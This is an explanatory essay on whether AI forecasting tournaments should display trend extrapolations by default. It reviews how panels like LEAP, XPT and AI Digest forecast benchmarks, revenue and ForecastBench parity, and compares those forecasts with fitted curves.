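# Should forecasting tournaments show forecasters trend extrapolations on AI questions by default?

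## What does it mean to show a trend extrapolation by default?

A forecasting tournament is a contest or panel in which many people give probabilities or numerical ranges for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A trend extrapolation is a simpler kind of forecast, made by fitting a curve to the past values of a quantity and extending it to the date in question. Tournaments now include many questions about artificial intelligence, covering quantities such as test scores, computing power and the share of working hours in which people use it, and many of these quantities have at least a few years of past data. Organisers can leave the curve off the answer screen or show it by default, which means that every forecaster sees it with the question, before answering and without asking for it.

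In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the highest accuracy that any AI model would have achieved on FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reprints the question as panelists saw it. Below the question, they read that the best model so far, OpenAI's o4-mini, had solved 19% of the problems as of 16 April 2025, and they could follow a link to a dashboard of earlier scores. They were not shown an extrapolation of those scores. Panelists entered a low, a middle and a high number for each date, and the median expert's middle numbers were 31%, 55% and 75%.

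A default trend extrapolation gives forecasters a line that carries recent growth forward. Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low (the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same of its own panel), and such a line might have raised some of them. It would also save busy forecasters the work of drawing one themselves. But people tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the limitations of expert surveys. If everybody relies on the same line, their forecasts share its errors, and averaging no longer removes them. Recent growth also can't continue indefinitely, since no model can score above 100%. No known published trial has tested default extrapolations on AI questions,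 so much of the evidence has to come from other fields.

### How a tournament turns opinions into scores

Every question needs a resolution rule, which states in advance who will decide the outcome and from what data. For FrontierMath, the institute named Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, with at least three outside experts as a fallback. If the problems changed, the institute would try to have models tested on the set as it stood in April 2025. This was a sensible precaution, because a line fitted to scores on one version and checked against another could miss for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a revised base set holds 295 problems, with 43 exceptionally hard ones in a separate tier.

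Forecasters answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, and a common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, 14 forecasters on the public platform Metaculus gave an 18% chance to the event in *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025). It did not happen, so their Brier score was 0.18², or about 0.03. Had it happened, the score would have been 0.82², or about 0.67. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, because someone who believes the chance is p but reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

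Forecasters usually answer numerical questions with quantiles. A 25th-percentile forecast is the number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. The institute's scoring rule for these forecasts penalizes errors in the two directions unequally, except at the median. If someone's 25th percentile is 23%, the penalty is 0.25 × 10 if the result is ten points higher, but 0.75 × 10 if it is ten points lower. Rules of this kind give forecasters reason to move towards a displayed trend line if they find it credible and to ignore it if they think it is wrong. Prizes can weaken this incentive because, as Murphy and colleagues note, large rewards for the very best performers give people a motive to report more extreme forecasts than they believe.

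Finally the organisers combine the answers into an aggregate forecast, often the median, because individual errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

It also matters who answers the questions. Organisers picked superforecasters for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Many finished in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Expert panels select people for their knowledge of the subject. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, includes both groups. Its first three monthly surveys drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

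The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy and for good written reasoning. Each survey has five or six questions. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey and the median expert spent 44, or seven to nine minutes per question. The true times may be longer, because the clock stopped whenever a panelist left the page. Still, that is little time to find a data series, fit a curve to it, question the curve and write down the reasoning. This is probably the most practical argument for having the platform do some of this work.

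### From a bare question to competing lines

A platform can do more or less of that work. With the FrontierMath question, the possibilities run roughly like this:

1. The bare question and its resolution rule.
2. The latest value, 19%.
3. A chart of past values. The best score was about 1% in June 2024 and 19% the following April.
4. A fitted line. A straight one through those two points climbs about 1.8 points a month, and so reaches 34% at the start of 2026 and 78% at the start of 2028. By 2031 it stands at an impossible 142%.
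5. The same line with an uncertainty band, whose width might come from how far earlier extrapolations of this sort had missed.
6. Several competing lines, for instance a straight one and one that bends as it nears 100%.

The important step is adding a fitted line to the chart, because the platform is then making its own forecast, and somebody has to choose the shape of the curve and which past data to use. Without the line, the platform only reports what has happened, although its choice of dates and axes will still influence people.

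The effect of that choice is easiest to see where researchers have already published a trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

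In April 2026 LEAP asked panelists to forecast the longest horizon by the end of the year, this time at 80% success, and gave 1.5 hours as the baseline. Doubling every seven months from there gives 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. It looks as if many panelists already had the seven-month trend in mind, though medians alone cannot prove it, and the published doubling time is for the 50% horizon. Showing them that trend might have changed their forecasts very little, but showing a steeper one might have changed them more. The year before, a LEAP panelist had written that METR's results implied growth of four to ten times a year, which would give between 4 and 7.5 hours.

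When to show the trend line is a separate decision. LEAP panelists see the baseline before they answer. In the Delphi method, which researchers have also used for AI forecasts, experts answer, receive anonymous feedback from the group and then answer again. A platform could similarly hold back the trend line until a forecaster has given a first answer, which would let the organisers measure how far each person moved. If someone says 31%, sees a line at 40% and settles on 34%, the model weight w, which is the share of the final answer that comes from the line, is (34 − 31) / (40 − 31), or one third. When the line comes first, the organisers don't learn what that person would have said without it, and they can estimate w only by hiding the line from a randomly chosen group.

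The remaining decision is whether forecasters see the extrapolation automatically or have to ask for it. LEAP already offers a lot on request. Its question about jobs linked to official US employment projections for 2033, so a professional extrapolation was one click away, and another question put the arithmetic behind a figure in a drop-down box. Forecasters in a hurry could skip both. A default display would reach them too, which is its appeal but also the source of most of the concern about it.

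### What AI panels show now

LEAP gives a historical baseline wherever one exists. Murphy and colleagues explain that this is meant to save effort on a slow and mentally tiring task. Panelists can enter their forecasts by dragging points on a time-series chart, in effect drawing the extrapolation themselves. The question texts of the first three surveys don't include any curve that the institute had fitted and extended into the future.

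The background information given with the questions varies widely. Most questions give a single recent value, such as the 6% of American adults who said they used AI for companionship every day. The question on how many scientific papers engage with AI came with charts covering 1985 to 2022. For some events, there was almost no data to fit a trend to. When LEAP asked about AI solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, for example, panelists learned that one of the seven had been solved by July 2025.

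Two questions went further. On electricity, panelists read that AI used an estimated 1.0% of American consumption in 2024. They also read other people's projections that all data centres would use 6.7 to 12% by 2028 and 4.6 to 9.1% in 2030, and that AI alone would use about 10% by 2030. This is close to showing several competing lines, but in words. The median expert forecast 7% for 2030, which is within the range of these projections, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether reading them influenced the forecasts.

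Only the question about jobs included a growth rate. Panelists saw that employment in a sample of white-collar occupations had grown 1.61% from May 2023 to May 2024, which compounds to about 10% over the six years to January 2031. Murphy and colleagues later compared the forecasts with "a recent linear trend" that gives 6.8%, a figure the panelists had not seen. The median expert expected 2%. Both trend figures are reasonable readings of recent history, so a platform that wanted to display one would have had to choose between them.

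Forecasters who want a trend extrapolation make their own when none is shown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also co-wrote the LEAP paper, explains how he forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips taken in driverless cars. He checked how the institute had arrived at its baseline of 0.27% for late 2024, looked at how other technologies had spread, and settled on a doubling every year. His forecasts were therefore 2.2% for 2027, after three doublings, and 17.3% for 2030, after six. Another panelist extended the planned growth in the fleet of Waymo, the only company then running such a service, and got 1.4% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. A third pointed out that Waymo had grown about 8.5-fold in a year, and at that rate its trips would exceed the country's total before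 the end of 2027. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 8%, less than half of Mayland's forecast.

Economists also draw on the historical record when they forecast the effects of AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Most of the economists expected substantial AI progress, yet their growth forecasts stayed close to recent rates, and they cited historical base rates among their reasons. An organiser who shows a trend line by default is therefore adding it to any extrapolations forecasters have already made themselves.

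Other AI tournaments show forecasters less information. Metaculus hosts questions from AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey, and its page for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows a crowd estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters, above an empty space for "key factors". A crowd estimate is also a displayed forecast, and people can rely on it much as they would on a trend line, but it comes from the judgement of other forecasters, who may or may not have consulted data.

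The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* later compared the superforecasters' expected growth in AI spending, 6.4 to 11% a year, with the 34 to 91% that Epoch AI assumes by default in one of its models. Epoch's starting figure for spending in that comparison is a 2023 estimate, so participants could not have seen it in 2022.

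Even showing only the latest value can go wrong. In its third survey, LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, and gave a baseline of 2.0%. The institute had taken this figure from an early version of a working paper. A later version put the share between 1.6 and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The survey page also described 2.0% as the average of a range that it had given a few lines earlier as 1.3 to 5.4%, but the midpoint of that range is about 3.4%.

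The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the 2% baseline shown on the screen and a little over four times the corrected baseline of 4.1%. Nobody knows whether panelists multiplied up from the 2% or pictured a workplace in 2030. The error fed directly into their answers if they multiplied, but it may have done no harm otherwise. An automatic exponential curve would have carried the error forward, because it multiplies its starting value by the same growth factor whatever that value is. A curve that started at 2% would have shown every forecaster, for every later year, about half of what the same growth gives from 4.1%.

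## How far off have forecasts of AI progress been?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems, and another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in short videos and classify images altered to fool them.

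*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. Forecasters expected the best system's score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The best system did slightly better than expected on video and slightly worse on altered images.

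Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which may have made the MMLU miss look worse than it was. The limit can't explain the miss on MATH, because Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores without that limit. AI systems reached 50.3% in 2022, a score around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

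The MATH miss came from a single model, though. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day the question closed. If Steinhardt had closed the question on 29 June, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high.

Some forecasters did better after seeing that jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, and he graded them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The MATH result fell within the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, but they again missed MMLU by a wide margin. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

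### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran in the summer and autumn of 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, to the scores that models later reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

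If these are the probabilities of a score at least that high, which is the natural reading, the experts were only mildly too low on these three, since outcomes with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. The superforecasters' probabilities are harder to defend.

Both groups did worse on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of this happening so soon at 8.6%, and superforecasters had put it at 2.3%. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected it in 2030.

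The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, so worse forecasting in general doesn't explain the superforecasters' lower numbers on AI.

### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

LEAP's median FrontierMath forecasts were 31% for the start of 2026 and 75% for the start of 2031. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the actual scores at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Models had passed the median forecast for 2031 more than four years early. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's later revision of the problem set may account for some of the rise, but it would have to account for 19 points to bring the score down to 75%.

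Todd sits on the panel himself and was more optimistic than most of it. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

The size of the error is less clear for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, because sources report different scores. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% since the survey closed. Todd gives a score of 53% and dates it to the end of 2025.

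The most likely reason for the gap is the test's small size. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the hard set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five (33%). Todd's 53% corresponds to eight, a difference of three problems, and the two figures probably describe different models or runs. The dates are close enough that one source may have used a model's release date and the other the date its score appeared. The lower figure is safer to use because the institute has said that the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

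Even the lower score, 33%, equals the panel's forecast for 2030. But the test is so small that the panel's 14% forecast for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so the panel was off by three problems at the lower score and six at the higher one. The same reader pointed out that when the panel answered, the leading models had solved only one problem each but three between them, and that GPT-5.2 had added just two more. The record score therefore rose fivefold while the number of problems solved by at least one model rose from three to five.

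Todd's tally includes other underestimates of AI progress. Most panelists expected models to have a three-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. The largest gap was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

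### Forecasts that were about right, or too high

A different group of forecasters did much better over part of the same period. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | Latest value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
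|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
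| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some entries in the table have two values because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the organisers updated the reference numbers some weeks later.

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. The forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest had recruited them mostly through social media and its own newsletter, most had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, so believing in fast progress does not seem to explain the group's accuracy.

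Some published forecasts have overestimated the speed of AI progress. AI 2027, a scenario written in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. In July 2026 they revised the estimate to about 75%.

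According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP's panelists were working from a mistaken baseline of 2%, so their 4% forecast implied that use would double. From the corrected baseline of 4.1%, use grew by about 40% to reach 5.7%. If those two estimates are comparable, the panelists underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth.

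Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. This is weak evidence of their skill, because anyone who assumed that nothing would change would also have been right.

In 2023, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found a similar split among questions in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the pattern differed for other measures of AI progress.

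Forecasts of AI progress have been too low on some questions but not on others, so showing forecasters trends in capabilities would address only part of the error. The clear underestimates are in test scores, mathematical milestones and company revenue, and most of them come from panels of generalists or of experts from many fields. A trend line could hardly have improved AI Digest's median forecast for FrontierMath. On work hours, correcting the baseline would have helped more than showing a steeper curve. On public concern about technology, anything that led forecasters to expect faster change would have made their forecasts worse.

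### Why the forecasts were low

Experienced forecasters learn that most things don't change much, and the XPT supports this. Over its 38 resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The habit of expecting little change, which works well elsewhere, could easily have led forecasters to put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold at 2.3%.

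General caution explains at best a small part of these underestimates, because the same participants expected far too much change in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year were 320,000 tonnes for superforecasters and 600,000 for experts, but the actual amount was 10,000. LEAP's experts also expected AI to improve, forecasting that the FrontierMath score would roughly quadruple by 2031.

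Todd blames two of his own mistakes. One was reading percentages linearly. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain of two points, which would take a model from 10% to 12%. When a score grows by a constant factor, the equivalent step is from 10% to 20%. Many LEAP panelists appear to have made the same mistake. Their median FrontierMath forecasts rise by 12 points a year from 2026 to 2028 and by less than seven points a year after that. The actual score roughly doubled from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% in December, and more than doubled again by September 2026.

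Panelists may instead have known this and expected the hardest problems to remain unsolved. We can't tell from the medians which explanation is right. Linear reading also doesn't apply to the revenue forecasts, which were in dollars.

Todd's second mistake was to doubt that the 2024 speed-up in progress would last. In early 2025 this was unclear, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. The revenue miss fits this pattern well. Many of AI Digest's respondents wrote that they expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. I hesitate to call this an error of reasoning, though, because a forecaster who can't tell which of two trends will continue has good reason to forecast something in between, and because Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario went wrong by assuming too much acceleration.

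Poor information explains more of the error than one might expect. In the XPT's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% by 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the news, perhaps for lack of time. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that AI Digest's organisers told respondents the record on Cybench was 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast was 62%, about 1.8 times the stated record. The same growth from 45% would have given 80%, close to the actual result of 82%. If respondents were instead adding percentage points, the correct baseline would have brought them to 72%, closing half the gap.

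Epoch AI has another explanation for Cybench, based on the few dozen respondents who gave reasons. Some hadn't extrapolated the trend at all, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. For revenue, Epoch AI checked how much an outdated baseline mattered. Threefold growth from $6.4 billion, the correct figure for the end of 2024, gives $19.2 billion, so correcting the baseline removes about $3 billion of the $14 billion error.

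Trend lines fitted to published scores cannot include unpublished results. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's second review that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. The same commenter guessed that Hypermind's charts of current scores had lowered the forecasts of poorly informed participants. If so, that is a reason for caution about showing forecasters any kind of display.

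### How many separate misses are there?

Many of these questions overlap. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the XPT, and a better language model tends to raise scores on all the benchmarks at once. If the outcomes of the XPT's four AI questions were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' would imply one in 32,000. Chances that low would show that the forecasters were badly wrong about AI. If a single cause drove all four, so that the others happened whenever the least likely one did, the chances would be 8.6% and 2.3%, and the result could be one piece of bad luck, at least for the experts.

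Forecasters' misses fall into roughly two episodes, the jump in language models' abilities in 2022 and the faster progress that began in 2024. Most of LEAP's misses belong to the second. The analysis for Open Philanthropy cites a study from before either episode, published in July 2021, of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. It found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had instead expected faster progress than occurred.

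Tallying forecasts before their closing dates also skews the count toward underestimates, because a record score can only go up. A forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proven wrong in 2026, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. This affects Todd's comparisons with forecasts for the end of 2026 and for 2030. It doesn't affect AI Digest's survey, which Epoch AI scored at its closing date and which has the most even balance of overestimates and underestimates.

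More closing dates would help to settle the matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. If AI progress slowed during one of them, organisers would learn whether the same forecasters still underestimated it.

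## Would trend extrapolations have been more accurate than the forecasters?

Forecasts that are too low justify showing a trend line only if the line would have been more accurate. The fairest test compares extrapolations published before the outcome with human forecasts of the same quantity from about the same time. Few cases fully meet that standard, but those that come closest suggest that extrapolation would have been more accurate than a broad panel of experts, though not more accurate than a crowd that was already following AI closely.

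### AI models as forecasters

The clearest case is about how well AI models themselves forecast, which the Forecasting Research Institute measures with a benchmark called ForecastBench. Every two weeks, the institute asks the models 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. Half are "dataset" questions, which software writes from data series such as inflation and share prices, and half are "market" questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty so that it can compare current models with superforecasters who answered a different set in 2024.

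In October 2025 the superforecasters' score was 0.081 and the best model's was 0.101 (lower is better). Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Assuming that rate stayed constant, they projected that the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close.

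In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and so were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The extrapolated date for parity was about four months too late, well inside its interval.

The institute had asked LEAP's panelists a similar question and published the answers in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The extrapolation's interval ends at about the start of 2028. Individual pundits' forecasts varied more. On a podcast in 2025, Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters,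 while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen's forecast was about as good as the extrapolation.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to calling the 2028 answer "bullish", because many of the respondents who gave early dates also argued that the milestone would mean little. They said that the human baseline dated from 2024, that many questions depended more on access to data than on judgement, and that with so many systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually pass by luck. This is a fair account of what they thought about AI, but it doesn't make their forecast more accurate. Believing that the test favoured AI gave people an extra reason to name an early date, and their median was still later than the trend line's.

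July 2026 is less certain to be the right date to score the forecasts against. LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, and in July the institute considered its results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. AI might not clearly beat the superforecasters until 2028, in which case their answer to LEAP's question would have been right. The experts' forecast of 2030 looks much harder to defend.

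The trend line and the outcome also involve somewhat different kinds of AI system. Bastani and colleagues fitted their line to models that had basic instructions and no access to news, whereas Cassi AI's system searches for current information and combines several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind such specialised systems. Allowing for that lag would move the outcome from July 2026 to January 2027, which is still close to the extrapolated date.

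Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that models may be copying human forecasts. In the October data, GPT-4.5's answers to market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Good Judgment also points out that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. These objections matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to replace human forecasters, but they matter less for comparing the trend line with the panel, because both predicted the same flawed leaderboard.

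A separate contest with live human opponents had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points.

Even in this favourable case, an organiser would have had to choose among several lines. Bastani and colleagues also extrapolated dataset and market questions separately, and projected parity in June 2026 for the former and March 2026 for the latter. The overall score is the average of the two, so its parity date should fall between them, but it came out at November, probably because different models held the records on each measure and so each line was fitted to different points. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and one first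 ranked above them on market questions in July. All three intervals contained the outcome, though the one for market questions was nearly four years wide.

### Spending and algorithms

The XPT is harder to score. Its superforecasters expected training spending to grow by 6 to 11% a year, far below the 34 to 91% that Epoch AI extrapolated. Hadshar puts the experts' range at 6 to 20%.

The two sides also disagreed about algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computation a given result requires each year. Epoch AI's range implies that efficiency multiplies by 1.6 to 4.5 a year, while the range was 1.2 to 1.6 for superforecasters and 1.4 to 1.7 for experts. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Epoch AI's model, the model's median date for AI causing global growth above 15% a year moved from 2036 to 2065.

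The ranges are not directly comparable. Epoch AI gave 80% intervals, while the tournament's figures come from the forecasters' median 5th and 95th percentiles. The spending forecasts also ran to 2050, and no one could sensibly expect recent growth to last that long. If it grew 91% a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $60 million in 2023 to more than ten times the world's current annual output by 2049. Forecasters could have expected fast growth at first and still predicted a low average rate to 2050.

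The forecasts for 2024 are a better test. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of that year to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million. Both were probably too low. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) counts among the successes of Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* the prediction that by 2023 AI revenue would be enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. Epoch AI's default figures of $60 million in 2023 and 34 to 91% growth give $80 million to $115 million for 2024.

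That is closer, but Epoch AI released its model in May 2023, seven months after the tournament closed. The growth rate since then is also hard to check, because developers no longer disclose how much computation went into most leading models.

The participants had an older trend to look at, but it was far too high. One team's notes included an extrapolation from 2018 that put the cost of the largest experiment of 2021 at between $200 million and $1.5 billion. The team compared this with GPT-3, which had cost about $4.6 million. The same trend reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. If the true 2024 figure was a few hundred million dollars, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of perhaps ten, and the old trend was too high by a factor of several hundred. Another team thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, which would have justified a flat line. A tournament that displayed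 the best-known spending trend in 2022 could easily have made its forecasts worse.

Much of the disagreement about algorithmic progress comes from the choice of data. The tournament's question covered one narrow measure, the computation needed to train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a system from 2012. By May 2019 that computation had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold improvement a year. This rate is at the top of the experts' range and near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, which covered language as well as images.

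One team did this extrapolation and projected a 382-fold improvement by 2024. Showing everyone the same trend line would have raised the superforecasters' forecasts a little and hardly changed the experts'. It might also have made the data look more reliable than they were. The data series was last updated in May 2019, and another team noticed that nobody seemed to be submitting new results. Without new results, we can't tell whose forecast was more accurate.

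### Benchmark scores

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted curves relating scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the computation used in training. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Fitted curves should therefore produce larger errors on tournament questions about one narrow test than on questions about a broad average.

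Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of their own. The one they chose first uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on how often people prefer its answers to another model's. This step assumes that the best models' ratings rise in a straight line. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score between 0 and 100%. They tested the method on 38 existing models, repeatedly fitting it to earlier models and predicting later ones. Its typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from release dates. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about longer forecasts.

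In February 2025 the team published predictions for January 2026 on three benchmarks. AI Digest's survey asked people about the same benchmarks at almost the same time. The team's predictions can be scored against the results at the end of 2025. The comparison below uses the team's forecasts for the best publicly known set-ups, except on RE-Bench, where the team made a forecast only for models with little added help.

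| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | AI Digest median, end of 2025 | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The fitted curves were slightly more accurate than the forecasters on software bugs and hacking, but much less accurate on machine-learning research. Both the curves and the forecasters were too low on two of the three. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their curves might be too low, because they had fitted almost everything to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. They expected that this change might speed up progress. After o3's announcement, AI Digest's respondents could allow for it.

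Showing these curves to AI Digest's respondents would have improved their forecasts little on the first two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, someone who answered 1.1 and gave the curve a third of the weight would have moved to 0.98, further from the actual result. LEAP's broader panel might have benefited more, but it didn't forecast these three benchmarks at the same time.

The tools given to a model can affect a forecast as much as the choice of trend curve. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. Their forecast for January 2026 was therefore either 54% or 87%, depending on the tools assumed. A display that showed the wrong one would have been off by 27 points because of that choice alone.

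Less formal extrapolations had similar trouble. In March 2025 Todd published figures for where a "continuation of trend" would put several AI capabilities by the end of 2026. By his own assessment, about three were on track and three or four implied progress that was too slow. Some of the underestimation that looks like human caution about AI was therefore also present in the trends people were extending.

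### A comparison from energy

Energy researchers have compared experts and fitted trends more systematically. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took past expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies, generated the forecasts that simple models would have made from various past years, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. Some models assumed that costs fall at a steady rate over time, and others that costs fall by a steady percentage each time total installed capacity doubles.

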